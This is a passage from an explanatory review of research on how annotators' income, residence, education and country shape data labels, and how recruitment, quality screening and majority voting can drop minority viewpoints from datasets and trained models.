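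Perceived status did appear in interactions for Egypt and China, meaning that its association with ratings in each of those countries differed from that in the United States, the model's comparison country. This does not show that low-status Egyptians were stricter than high-status Egyptians, or how low-status people rate in general. The recruitment figures suggest that each half had between 50 and about 200 people from each country, so a few individuals could have influenced the estimates.

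Status may well have different effects in different countries. A wealthy Egyptian who reads English every day at work and a poor American who has never spoken anything else bring very different experience of English to the comments. Maurer and colleagues also found that country, moral values and perceived status interacted with the length and complexity of the text. Reading difficulty could produce this pattern even if annotators held the same views, because someone who cannot follow a long English sentence may rate only its most noticeable words.

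To limit misunderstanding, Davani and colleagues accepted only people who said they read and write English well, and removed anyone who failed one of five control questions. Annotators could also choose "I do not understand this message". People in North America, Oceania and Western Europe did so for about 6 per cent of comments, compared with about 2 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa and in the region covering China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam. People in Japan or Vietnam probably did not understand English comments better than Americans did, but they may have been less willing to admit confusion. If so, some of the ratings still contain measurement error from misunderstood comments.

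The English requirement also limits what D3CODE can show about class. In many of the 21 countries, fluent English speakers tend to have long schooling and comfortable incomes, so the poorest people had little chance of taking part. Davani and colleagues acknowledge that their data reflect local inequalities in who does this kind of work.

About half of the effects that survived in at least one half of the annotators survived in both. The rest could still be real. If every effect were real but had only a two-in-three chance of surviving in each half, about half of those that survived at least once would survive both times. Still, the split shows that a single sample, even one of more than 2,000 people, is not enough to establish an interaction between status and country.

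### Attitudes to the particular comment

The fourth dataset, by Kumar and colleagues, was too large for Maurer and colleagues to analyse in full, so they fitted their model to three random subsets, about 16 per cent of the data in total. Two annotator characteristics were associated with toxicity ratings in all three subsets. People gave lower ratings to comments they were happy to see online, and higher ratings to comments they thought a website should remove.

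These answers are much closer to the label than income or education is. Someone who thinks a comment should be taken down has already judged it, so the association is little help in explaining where the judgement came from. The answers could still help to explain disagreement. Suppose two annotators both call a comment toxic, but only one wants it removed. They differ about what a website should allow, and a single toxicity label would not record that difference.

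### Why an effect that did not survive may not be zero

These results include no data on residence, so they provide no direct evidence about rural and urban annotators. If the method did not retain an effect of income or education, that effect may be absent, or it may be too small or uncertain for the method to detect.

In the refitted POPQUORN model with annotator baselines, people with a high school diploma rated comments 0.024 points higher than people with a college degree (standard error 0.081). The data are compatible with any difference from about 0.14 points lower to 0.18 points higher, so a gap of half a point is very unlikely, but a gap of a tenth of a point is still possible.

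Whether the data could reveal an effect of income depends on which groups we compare. If the 1,385 annotators that Maurer and colleagues kept had the same mix of incomes as the full corpus, about 66 of them earned less than $10,000. In a simple comparison of people's average ratings, the difference between this group and everyone else would have to be about 0.35 standard deviations for a study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The gap between Black and white workers' ratings of anti-Black posts in the study by Sap and colleagues was 0.30, so a gap between the poorest annotators and the rest could be as large as this well-known racial difference and still go undetected.

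Comparing people who earn less than $50,000 with those who earn more would be much stronger because each group would have roughly 700 people, enough to detect a gap of about 0.15 standard deviations. The results are therefore reasonable evidence against a large general difference between lower- and higher-income American crowd workers, but weak evidence about the poorest. These figures do not account for the strong shrinkage, which makes small effects even harder to detect. Maurer and colleagues describe their approach as quite conservative.

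Differences that depend on the comment are even harder to find. The filtered corpus had about four annotators per comment, and under 5 per cent of annotators were in the lowest income bracket. If the researchers had assigned comments at random, about 82 per cent of comments would have had no rating from anyone in that bracket. If poor annotators object to a particular kind of joke about poverty, the data may contain almost no such jokes that a poor person read. Maurer and colleagues warn that, for many items, only people from majority groups will ever provide labels.

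### How much variation comes from the posts themselves

Whether a difference by education or income matters also depends on how it compares with the other reasons labels vary. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025) studied 6,920 English and Spanish tweets, each of which six people had labelled as sexist or not. Removing rare groups left 656 annotators. The model included baselines for tweets and annotators, plus gender, age, ethnicity, education and region.

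The paper attributes 92 per cent of the variation to tweets and, in its abstract, about 8 per cent to demographic factors. Its own variance estimates do not support those descriptions. In a model of yes-or-no labels, the unexplained variation in a single label has a fixed value of π²/3, or 3.29. Adding this to the published estimates gives the following shares:

| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
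|---|---|---|
| Differences between tweets | 33.72 | 78.7% |
| Differences between annotators | 5.54 | 12.9% |
| Difference between the two languages | 0.30 | 0.7% |
| Unexplained variation in single labels | 3.29 | 7.7% |

Tweets, annotators and languages together account for the 92 per cent. The remaining 8 per cent is unexplained variation, and the calculation gives no separate share for demographic traits. The conclusion that tweets matter most still holds, since they account for nearly four fifths of the variation. Many tweets were presumably so plainly sexist or harmless that almost anyone would have labelled them the same way.

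Education made a difference in this study, even with annotator baselines. The odds of calling a tweet sexist were 0.63 times as high for people with only a high school education as for people with a bachelor's degree. If someone with a bachelor's degree had a 50 per cent chance of calling a borderline tweet sexist, an otherwise similar person with a high school education would have a 39 per cent chance. Since most tweets were not borderline, the same effect would reduce the overall share of "sexist" labels by only about three percentage points.

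Giorgi and colleagues reported the opposite pattern for hate speech, where people with a high school diploma saw more hate. Both results could be correct, since sexism and hate speech are different labels and the sexism annotators came from 45 countries. But the results don't support a general rule that less educated annotators are either more lenient or stricter about offensive material.

A simpler model was again misleading when Mohammadi and colleagues compared people with master's and bachelor's degrees. Without baselines for tweets and annotators, it estimated that people with master's degrees were much less likely to call a tweet sexist (a coefficient of −0.506, p < 0.001). With those baselines, the coefficient was 0.048 and no longer significant. In POPQUORN, annotator baselines had changed only the uncertainty, but here the estimate itself moved close to zero. This may be because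 annotators with different degrees had seen different tweets, which the simpler model did not account for.

The annotators' share of 12.9 per cent is the variation between them that their recorded traits do not explain. It corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.4 on the model's scale, roughly five times the high school effect. Two people of the same gender, age group, ethnicity, education and region would therefore usually differ by much more than the average gap between people with a high school education and those with a bachelor's degree.

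## Whether group membership predicts a person's labels or changes the trained model

People with the same recorded traits often label the same item differently, so an average for rural or low-income annotators may be a poor predictor of any one person's labels. Statisticians call treating a fact about a group as a fact about its members the "ecological fallacy". But a group difference too small to predict one person's answer could still shift a dataset labelled by thousands of people, and perhaps the model trained on it.

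### What a gap between averages reveals about one person

Suppose 60 per cent of rural annotators and 50 per cent of urban annotators call a joke offensive, and we have to guess the answers of 100 people from each group. If we don't know who is rural, the best strategy is to guess "offensive" every time, which is right for 110 of the 200 people. If we do know, guessing "offensive" is right for 60 of the rural people, and either guess is right for 50 of the urban people. The total is still 110, so knowing where people live doesn't improve our guesses.

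Group membership improves guesses of this kind only when the groups fall on opposite sides of 50 per cent. If only 40 per cent of urban annotators objected to the joke, knowing each annotator's group would raise the number of correct guesses from 100 to 120.

In the original example, knowing where someone lives improves our prediction slightly, because we can put the chance that they object at 60 per cent for a rural person and 50 per cent for an urban person, instead of 55 per cent for everyone. But residence accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation in answers. If we picked one person from each group at random, there would be a 30 per cent chance that only the rural person objects, a 20 per cent chance that only the urban person does, and a 50 per cent chance that they agree.

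### Do groups help to predict individual labels?

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues tested whether group membership predicts a person's labels, using the toxicity dataset by Kumar and colleagues, which has 17,280 annotators. They sampled 5,002 of them, who had given about 22 ratings each, and trained models to predict whether a particular person would call a new comment toxic.

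Each model had a shared part that processed the comment and a final layer for each annotator, which could learn that person's labeling habits. One version added a layer for each group, such as women or people with a master's degree. A control version had the same extra layers, but the researchers shuffled the annotators among the groups so that the layers no longer matched their real traits.

The researchers tried gender, age, education and sexual orientation, and none produced a significant gain. They scored the models with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 here and gives equal weight to toxic and non-toxic labels. For women, the score was 62.2 without group layers, 62.3 with them and 62.4 with shuffled groups. For people aged 18 to 24, the group layers raised the score from 59.4 to 60.4, but shuffled groups raised it to 60.5.

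This result shows only that group membership adds little once a model has been trained on a person's own labels. A person's traits might still help when nothing else is known about that person. The comments were also a general mix, and Orlikowski and colleagues expected group layers to be more useful for comments about the groups themselves.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) went on to test models on annotators not seen in training. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 Americans gave 147,297 labels for how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text was. They fine-tuned (further trained) the language model Llama 3 8B on these labels. Some versions received only the text, while others also received the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number, or both.

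When the same annotators appeared in the training and test data, the traits improved predictions a little and the ID number improved them much more. Using both was hardly better than using the ID number alone. When all the test annotators were new, the traits made almost no difference. An ID number cannot help predict the labels of someone who was not in the training data, but traits should have helped if the model had learned how groups differ.

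The earlier gain from traits came mainly from annotators whose combination of traits was unique. If a dataset has only one Asian woman in her early sixties with a graduate degree, that description identifies her as surely as an ID number would, and the model can learn her personal labeling habits from it. The traits brought no consistent improvement for annotators with common combinations.

### Asking a model to answer as "a rural, low-income woman"

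If traits predict so little about a new person's labels even after training, there is little reason to trust a language model that has only been told to label items as "a rural, low-income woman" would. Researchers do write such profiles. *Necessary for What?* (2026) includes one for an invented survey respondent that lists about 15 details, including her metropolitan residence and household income.

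*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested simpler profiles on 23 models, using ratings of politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. It compared the probabilities each model gave to the five possible ratings with the ratings that real members of a group gave the same text. Without a profile, the models matched white and college-educated annotators best, so they are poor stand-ins for an average annotator.

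Adding a profile helped most "base" models, which have learned only to predict text. On average, it didn't help instruction-tuned models, the kind people normally use. It made the match worse for Black annotators. The table shows, in points on the five-point scale, how far each group's offensiveness ratings differed from the overall average and how far a profile shifted the instruction-tuned models' ratings.

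| Group | Real difference | Shift caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.21 | +0.32 |
| White | −0.07 | −0.10 |
| Asian | −0.01 | +0.04 |
| Women | +0.01 | +0.16 |
| Men | +0.02 | −0.02 |

Women's offensiveness ratings were almost exactly average, but models told to answer as a woman rated the comments as more offensive. Occhipinti and colleagues call this a stereotype. They also think the models exaggerated the difference for Black annotators, but that is less certain. The ratings come from POPQUORN, where comparisons between racial groups had standard errors of about 0.16 points once Maurer and colleagues added annotator baselines, so the real difference could easily be as large as the simulated one or close to zero.

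Profiles of people with a high school education slightly improved the match with annotators, while profiles of people with graduate degrees made it worse, so the effects did not simply follow social status. Larger models matched annotators better overall but did not respond better to profiles. The researchers tested only models with published weights and up to 70 billion parameters, so the strongest current systems may behave differently.

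They also stopped at two traits per profile, because narrower groups had too few annotators for a stable comparison. This excludes three-trait profiles such as "rural, low-income woman." The problem would be worse in the Kannauj study, because checking a simulated village woman's labels requires reliable labels from real village women, and the women's labels there were close to random.

A profile can get a group's average right and still misrepresent its members by making them too alike. *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* (2026) compared simulated and human answers to survey questions, measuring socio-economic status by class, household finances, education and income. The results suggested that short profiles reduce the variety within groups and exaggerate the differences between them. The closest test to rural India is *Misalignment of LLM-Generated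 Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025), in which human answers from Bangladesh scored higher than simulated ones. It varied the simulated people's religion, gender and politics, but not their residence or income.

### When traits do improve predictions

Two studies from 2026 give more support for using annotators' traits. In *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, Cai and Zafarani (2026) made 1,400 random splits of the Measuring Hate Speech corpus into training and test data, with no comment or annotator appearing in both. For each split, they compared a model that saw only the text with one that also saw the annotator's traits.

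Traits helped more when:

- annotators mostly agreed about the training comments but disagreed about the test comments
- there was more training data
- more of the combinations of traits in the test data had also appeared in training.

These conditions make sense because a model learns how a group labels more easily when the training labels are consistent, and traits add little when everyone agrees about a comment. The correlations were mostly modest, however. In the version with three labels (hateful, unclear and not hateful), the gain from traits correlated at −0.32 with disagreement in the training data, 0.26 with disagreement in the test data and 0.16 with the overlap in combinations. The 1,400 divisions also reuse the same corpus, so they are much weaker evidence than 1,400 separate datasets would be.

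Cai and Zafarani measured gains in AUC, the percentage chance that a model scores a randomly chosen "hateful" label above a randomly chosen "not hateful" one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50, and a perfect model gives 100. In one favourable case, real traits raised the AUC from 64.7 to 66.0 and shuffled traits lowered it to 64.5, so the traits carried a little real information.

They then compared several methods on the hate speech corpus and on POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings. The table shows how many points of AUC the traits added for some of these methods.

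| Method | Hate speech, new annotators | POPQUORN, same annotators as in training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, given a profile without training | −0.78 | −2.23 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, fine-tuned with profiles | +0.49 | +2.43 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, fine-tuned with profiles | +0.60 | +7.53 |
| BERTweet, with traits used mainly when the text leaves the model unsure | +0.32 | +4.16 |

Cai and Zafarani attribute the larger gains in POPQUORN to its contentious comments and small number of training comments. Those may be part of the reason, but POPQUORN was also the dataset in which the models had already seen the test annotators. With only 262 annotators, many profiles could have identified individual people, as they did in *Beyond Demographics*. For new annotators, none of the trained methods in this comparison gained as much as one point. Mistral-7B, given profiles without training, gained 1.8 points but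 lost 8.1 on POPQUORN.

Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, reported much larger improvements. Their model turns a person's full set of traits into a list of numbers. Training moves these lists closer together for people who give a comment the same label and further apart for people who disagree. Zhang and Çöltekin argue that Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) missed the value of traits because they considered one trait at a time and tried to learn a separate layer for each person from about 20 labels.

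That criticism is reasonable, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on the comparison. The table shows F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1, with three encoders (programs that convert text into numbers).

| Encoder | Hate speech, text only | Hate speech, with traits | Toxicity, text only | Toxicity, with traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 0.415 | 0.725 | 0.486 | 0.645 |
| BERT | 0.698 | 0.708 | 0.593 | 0.629 |
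| RoBERTa | 0.702 | 0.710 | 0.613 | 0.645 |

Annotator traits added only 0.01 to 0.04 to the score with two of the three encoders. Zhang and Çöltekin highlight the third, Sentence-BERT, where traits seem to help much more. But that gain is over a text-only model that scored 0.415 on the hate speech data, lower than the roughly 0.60 it would have scored by calling every comment hateful.

The researchers also split the data by comment, not by annotator, and all but one of the 2,316 people in the hate speech data appeared in the training set. Each person's profile had half a dozen or more traits, so many profiles must have been unique or nearly so, and the model could have used them to identify individuals.

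The study does include income. After training, 71 per cent of an annotator's nearest neighbours in the model had the same income bracket, compared with 34 per cent expected by chance. Zhang and Çöltekin take such clustering as a sign that income is associated with how people judge hate speech. But some clustering by income would appear even if income had nothing to do with the labels, because the model calculates each person's position from their traits. Two people with identical traits have the same position however differently they label.

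The studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Traits can improve predictions for annotators whose labels are already in the training data, largely by helping to identify them. For new annotators, traits help a little when a comment is ambiguous and the training data contain enough similar people. Such a small improvement is compatible with real differences between groups, because a gap of ten percentage points accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation in labels.

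### How small differences add up in a dataset

A client training a model usually wants to know how a pool of annotators will label, rather than how one person will. In the earlier example, 60 per cent of rural and 50 per cent of urban annotators found a joke offensive. A majority vote would label it offensive 65 per cent of the time with three rural annotators and 50 per cent of the time with three urban ones. With panels of 11, the figures would be 75 and 50 per cent. Voting in panels of that size widens the gap from ten points to 25, although residence still predicts any single answer poorly.

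In *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators' Demographic Characteristics*, Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh (2020) tested whether such differences affect the trained model. They used classifiers that detect personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. For each demographic trait, they selected comments that at least six people from each of two groups had labelled. They then trained 20 classifiers on each group's labels for the same comments and tested them on a mix of both groups' labels.

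| Trait | Average F1 by group | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Education | High school or less 0.873, more than high school 0.839 | Yes |
| Age | Under 30 0.863, over 30 0.883 | Yes |
| First language | English 0.816, other 0.764 | Yes |
| Gender | Men 0.829, women 0.838 | No |

The education result is the most relevant to low-income annotators, and it does not support the idea that less educated people produce worse labels. Classifiers trained on the less educated group's labels found more of the attacks than those trained on the more educated group's labels, and were about as good at recognizing harmless comments. They also predicted the more educated group's labels better (0.861) than classifiers trained on that group's own labels did (0.830).

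The less educated annotators may just have marked attacks more readily. If the two groups had different ideas of what counts as an attack, we would expect each classifier to do best on its own group's labels, and this did not happen.

The significance tests are less convincing than they look. The 20 classifiers for each group learned from the same comments and overlapping sets of annotators, so they show how much results vary between training runs but not how much they would vary with different people. Two random groups of annotators might also have produced "significantly" different classifiers. Al Kuwatly and colleagues could have checked this by shuffling people between groups, as Orlikowski and colleagues later did.

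### Changing who labels the test

A model's measured accuracy also depends on who labeled the test data. In *Impact of Annotator Demographics on Sentiment Dataset Labeling*, Ding, You and colleagues (2022) took 500 short videos of people speaking to a camera and had American workers on Prolific rate how positive or negative the speaker was. They compared these ratings with the predictions of three models trained on the dataset's original labels.

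The researchers divided their annotators into 16 groups by age and sex, then searched for the mixtures of groups whose labels were closest to and furthest from the original labels. For one model, accuracy was 77.8 per cent against the closest mixture and 72.9 per cent against the furthest. This 4.9-point drop is the basis for the paper's headline claim that annotators' backgrounds can change accuracy by more than 4.5 per cent.

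That figure comes from an extreme case. When Ding and colleagues weighted the groups to match the United States population, the three models scored between zero and 1.2 points lower than with the closest mixture. Each video had only about 15 ratings across the 16 groups, so a mixture that weighted small groups heavily could depend on very few people. Such noisy labels would lower any model's score, even if the groups saw the videos the same way.

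The researchers did not retrain the models on the new ratings, so the experiment shows only that a different set of annotators can make the same model look better or worse. They did not test whether a skewed pool of annotators produces a worse model.

### Newer tests of the trained model

In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained models on skewed labels from simulated annotators. Half of the simulated population was lenient, or less likely to call a tweet offensive, and half was strict, or more likely to. A balanced pool had six annotators of each type for every tweet, and a skewed pool had nine lenient and three strict.

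The skewed pool hardly affected F1 for offensive language, but it made the models' probabilities less accurate. In the joke example, 55 per cent of the population finds the joke offensive if rural and urban people are equally numerous, but only 52.5 per cent of a pool that is three quarters urban does. A model trained on that pool would underestimate the probability but still label the joke offensive. Such errors matter if, for instance, a website uses the probabilities to decide which posts a moderator sees first.

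The results for hate speech were less stable, because few tweets received that label. For tweets that annotators disagreed about, the balanced pool seemed to produce better models on both measures. This agrees with Cai and Zafarani's finding that annotators' backgrounds matter most for ambiguous items. But Eckman and colleagues built the difference between the two types of annotator into the simulation, so we can't learn from it how large such differences are among real people.

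Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, used feedback from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five of a language model's answers to prompts about gender. They then fine-tuned seven models on ratings from different groups, using the same number of ratings from each group in a comparison.

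Models trained on ratings from liberals scored 5.0 percentage points better on emotional awareness than models trained on ratings from conservatives, and training on white participants' ratings rather than Black participants' improved the score by 4.7 points. On toxicity, models trained on women's ratings scored 3.4 points better than those trained on men's. Some technical choices, including how to handle disagreement between raters, had larger effects.

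This is the most direct evidence that the choice of annotators can change a language model's behaviour. It would be stronger with a comparison between random groups of the same size. People within each group disagreed a lot (Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.33 and 0.44), so models trained on two random halves of the participants might also differ by a few points. Ali and colleagues recorded gender, age, ethnicity and politics, but did not compare people by income or residence.

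Some indirect evidence about income comes from a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues, cited in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026). In that study, models trained on human feedback moved closer to the opinions of liberal, higher-income and more educated people. A skewed pool of annotators could explain this, but so could the annotators' instructions or the companies' choice of training material.

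The 2018 sentiment dataset by Díaz and colleagues records annotators' residence and income, so researchers could use it to test directly how both affect a trained model. *Beyond Demographics* included this dataset but used only the four traits that all five of its sources shared. Researchers could train one set of models on rural people's labels, another on urban people's and a third on labels from random groups of the same size, then do the same for income. The results would apply mainly to older Americans because the dataset's annotators were all over 50, as Occhipinti and colleagues point out.

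## How minority viewpoints are lost between recruitment and the final label

Suppose 35 per cent of a country's people live in rural areas, and 60 per cent of them object to a certain kind of joke, compared with 30 per cent of everyone else. Overall, 40.5 per cent of the country objects. If only 15 per cent of annotators are rural and three annotators chosen at random label each joke, a majority vote will call such a joke offensive about 27 per cent of the time. This happens even though nobody misunderstands the task or answers carelessly. Rural opinion is underrepresented in the labels because the platform has too few rural annotators and because many of those it does have are outvoted. Quality checks can remove still more rural annotators.

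### Who joins the platforms

Flores-Saviaga, Li and colleagues (2020), in *The Challenges of Crowd Workers in Rural and Urban America*, asked 421 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States about the advantages and challenges of doing crowd work where they lived. Of the workers, 290 lived in urban areas, 114 in rural areas and 17 in what the researchers called "super rural" areas. The researchers tried to reach people outside cities, so the numbers do not measure the rural share of the platform's workers.

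The table gives the percentage of each group who raised the main themes.

| Theme | Urban | Rural | Super rural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure as a challenge | 26% | 33% | 63% |
| Onboarding as a challenge | 31% | 24% | 38% |
| Income as a challenge | 19% | 15% | 31% |
| Flexibility as an advantage | 23% | 24% | 44% |

The differences between urban and rural workers are small enough to be due to chance. The super rural figures come from only 17 people, so 63 per cent is ten or eleven people, but a gap that wide is probably real. Workers outside cities who complained about infrastructure usually said they could not get high-speed broadband, while urban workers complained of patchy connections when they moved around the city.

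New workers had to learn which tools to use, how to recognise legitimate tasks and how to start earning while the platform offered beginners only some of the work. Urban workers found the pay too low for their cost of living. Rural workers were more concerned that the pay was irregular, but they valued the income because their areas had few other jobs.

The survey covered only people already working on the platform, so it missed those whose connection was too slow or who gave up while learning the system. It therefore probably understates the barriers that keep rural people out.

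Rural people who do join a crowd platform may not be typical of where they live. Flores-Saviaga and colleagues scored workers on individualism and attitude to time, and concluded that rural and urban workers did not differ. They suggest that Mechanical Turk attracted people with a similar mindset wherever they lived. The evidence is thin, since it covers only two traits, and the reported p-value for attitude to time (0.02) would normally count as a significant difference. But if they are right, adding rural crowd workers to a project will add fewer typically rural views than expected from their number.

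Figures on who works on the platforms are mostly old or come from single projects. In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023), 66 per cent of a pool of American Mechanical Turk workers were Democrats and 23 per cent Republicans. Rural Americans vote Republican more often than urban Americans do, so a pool like this may also have too few rural people, although party is a poor predictor of where any one person lives.

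Much annotation is now done by full-time staff at firms, which can be harder to join than a platform. Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022), in *Whose AI Dream?*, interviewed 25 annotators in India, all of whom had a degree in engineering or technology. The researchers suspected their recruitment agency had selected for degrees, but the annotators said firms would not hire anyone without one. Managers described similar hiring in Nepal, Kenya and the Philippines. One said a degree was a quick way to screen for English, computer skills and some grasp of what the labels were for.

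An annotator told the researchers that a sixth grader could do the work with some training, but the firms' hiring rule would exclude most of the women who took part in Kannauj. Nearly half of the annotators had found their jobs through a friend, classmate or fellow graduate, which also tends to bring in similar people. Annotators typically stayed for 12 to 18 months. Firms saw this turnover as a source of diversity, but Wang and colleagues point out that replacing people under the same hiring rules produces a similar workforce.

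### Recruiting the people who are missing

The obvious remedy is to deliberately recruit rural and low-income annotators. Some firms, including Karya, already do this, and Wang and colleagues mention government-backed programmes in China that bring labelling jobs to remote areas. A project can also set quotas and recruit until it fills them, as opinion pollsters do.

Quotas depend on knowing annotators' backgrounds. In *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024), a dataset builder who wanted annotators from varied backgrounds pointed out that asking about some personal attributes may be illegal in certain countries. Even where asking is legal, people may not want to tell a client they have never met their income, particularly if they suspect the answer will affect whether they get the work.

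A project can also fill a quota without recruiting a representative group. If it advertises only online and in English, its rural annotators may be graduates who have returned to their villages. A quota that combined residence with schooling or income would do better, though it would take longer to fill.

Díaz and colleagues warn that including marginalised people can harm them if nobody considers how the data will be used. For instance, a company might pay low-income villagers to label posts about poverty, then use a model trained on their labels to flag welfare claims as suspicious. Publishing annotators' backgrounds can also make them identifiable, especially when only a few share the same traits.

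### Quality checks that remove dissenters

Clients have good reason to screen annotators. In the study of American election posts, some of the first workers answered every question the same way, and stricter entry rules stopped this. But common checks do not measure carelessness directly.

Many clients on Mechanical Turk required a minimum approval rate, the share of a worker's past tasks that clients had accepted. Díaz and colleagues cite a survey in which 94 per cent of crowd workers had had work rejected or had gone unpaid for it, often because the instructions were unclear. Six rejections in a beginner's first 100 tasks give her an approval rate of 94 per cent, which fails a 95 per cent threshold, while a worker with six rejections in 1,000 tasks has a rate of 99.4 per cent. A beginner who misreads a few badly translated tasks can therefore lose access to later tasks that she would have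 understood.

Other checks compare annotators with one another, which penalises anyone whose honest opinion is unusual. In the example at the start of this section, 34.5 per cent of all annotators object to a joke of this kind. In a three-person vote, a rural annotator who objects is outvoted if neither of the other two objects, which happens 43 per cent of the time (0.655²). One who does not object is outvoted only if both of the others object, which happens 12 per cent of the time (0.345²). Overall, rural annotators match the majority label on 69 per cent of items and other annotators on 79 per cent.

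That ten-point difference can have a large effect when the client sets a pass mark. If the client keeps only annotators who match the majority on at least 75 of 100 such items, 14 per cent of rural annotators will pass, compared with about 85 per cent of the others. The rural share of the pool would fall from 15 per cent to about 3 per cent, even though all the annotators were equally careful.

Few datasets consist entirely of items that divide people this way. Suppose only 20 of the 100 items divide them, everyone matches the majority on 95 per cent of the rest, and the pass mark is 90. Then 56 per cent of rural annotators and 80 per cent of the others would pass, and the rural share would fall to 11 per cent. This loss is smaller but still considerable, and it would be hard to notice because agreement among the remaining annotators would rise.

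Checks for carelessness work better on questions whose answers nobody could reasonably dispute, such as whether a post mentions a woman. The client could also repeat a few items to see whether the annotator gives the same answers. Repetition will not catch someone who consistently misreads the question, which is a problem to address in pre-testing.

A check question can easily contain an opinion. Díaz and colleagues describe a hypothetical toxicity project whose builders reject annotators for failing to call certain tweets toxic, because the builders agreed that those tweets were unambiguous. They openly do this to keep out people who take part in hateful online communities. This makes sense if the dataset is meant to follow the builders' standard, but if it is meant to record the range of public opinion, the screening removes part of that range before labeling begins.

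### What clients ask for

Wang and colleagues also interviewed 10 managers and 12 people who used labelled data, most of them engineers or researchers. All 12 ranked quality and cost as their two main concerns, and in practice quality meant a measured accuracy rate. In the Indian firms, each reviewer checked every label from four or five annotators. A senior reviewer then checked a sample, and a project manager checked again before delivery. Accuracy was usually about 98 per cent by that stage. Labels that reviewers sent back did not count towards the annotator's daily target.

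Annotators had little influence on the labeling standard. One described a client who rejected a batch of road images because the team had not separated dry grass from gravel, a distinction the guidelines had not mentioned. The annotator argued that the distinction was pointless where a fence would keep the car away from both, but his objection was seen as laziness.

Most of these annotators worked on images and video for self-driving cars, where a label is usually right or wrong, so strict checking is reasonable. If a firm reviewed labels for offensive jokes in the same way, an annotator who disagreed with the reviewer would have to change the label. The finished dataset would then show almost complete agreement. Publishing every annotator's label would not reveal the disagreement, because the reviewers would already have removed it.

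Clients may not intend this. In *A hunt for the Snark*, Kapania, Taylor and Wang (2023) drew on 16 interviews and a survey of 44 practitioners who build or use AI datasets. The practitioners understood annotator diversity fairly well but rarely planned for it. One obstacle was that they could not see whom the suppliers hired. The clients in *Whose AI Dream?* also knew little about their annotators. Kapania and colleagues also describe widespread resistance to accommodating diversity, which they trace to a belief that good data should be neutral and objective.

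Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues, in *Making Data Work Count*, observed a related habit at two outsourcing centres in India, where counting was part of the daily routine and people presumed that everything in annotation could be counted. An accuracy rate suits that approach much better than a report that villagers and graduates read the same joke differently. The three studies support one another but are not fully independent, since Ding Wang of Google Research is an author of all three.

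Clients can change some of this through their contracts. They can specify the mix of annotators and let reviewers return a label only if it breaks the written instructions, not because it reflects an unusual opinion. Such terms would probably raise the price, because the firm would have to recruit beyond its usual colleges and could no longer use agreement as a cheap measure of quality.

### How the majority vote overrules a minority

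Even if every rural annotator passes the quality checks, rural annotators will rarely be the majority on an item. When 15 per cent of annotators are rural and three are chosen at random to label each item, at least two of the three are rural on only 6 per cent of items. The table shows how often each possible panel would label the joke offensive by majority vote.

| Rural annotators on the panel | Share of items | Chance of an "offensive" label |
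|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 22% |
| One | 32.5% | 34% |
| Two | 5.7% | 50% |
| Three | 0.3% | 65% |

Weighting each chance by its share of items gives 27 per cent, which is much closer to the result for a panel with no rural members (22 per cent) than for an all-rural one (65 per cent). It is also lower than the share of annotators who object (34.5 per cent), because a vote between two labels exaggerates the larger side's view.

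Hiring more annotators from the same pool makes this worse. With 11 annotators on each panel, the mixed panel would label the joke offensive only 14 per cent of the time, while an all-rural panel would do so 75 per cent of the time. Larger panels reduce random error, but they also reduce the chance that a minority view will win by luck.

The vote is right if the aim is to record what most people in the country think, since 59.5 per cent do not object. Even a panel drawn from a representative pool, with 35 per cent rural annotators, would call the joke offensive only 36 per cent of the time. But a model trained on the winning labels cannot learn that most rural people object.

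Majority voting is nevertheless the most common way to settle disagreements in hate speech data. In *Web(er) of Hate*, Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) reviewed 135 datasets and found that 48 used a simple majority. Another 27 brought in additional annotators, and eight held meetings to resolve disagreements.

Nine datasets excluded items on which annotators disagreed. In the example, this would keep only the 32 per cent of items on which all three agreed, and the panel would have called 13 per cent of those offensive. Dropping disputed items suppresses the minority's objections more thoroughly than voting on them does, though a client might think it more cautious.

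A few datasets instead apply a label once a set number of annotators choose it. If one objection were enough, the joke would be labelled "offensive" 72 per cent of the time. But a panel with no rural members would give it that label 66 per cent of the time under the same rule, so the lower threshold mainly makes the whole dataset stricter.

Reserving places for each group addresses the problem more directly. Sap and colleagues and Goyal and colleagues both fixed how many annotators from each group rated each item. Reserving one place in three for a rural annotator would raise the chance of an "offensive" label from 27 to 34 per cent and guarantee at least one rural opinion on every item. At current prices for small panels, though, a project may be able to afford only one rural opinion per item. Even with 20 annotators per item, the number that Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos suggest, a random draw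 from this pool would include only three rural people on average.

### Whose labels the vote matches

In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) used kappa to measure how closely individual annotators agreed with the majority vote in eight labelling tasks. The majority vote matched most annotators about equally well for joy, but for disgust, 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3. In the 2018 sentiment dataset by Díaz and colleagues, more than 450 of the 1,481 annotators agreed very little with the majority.

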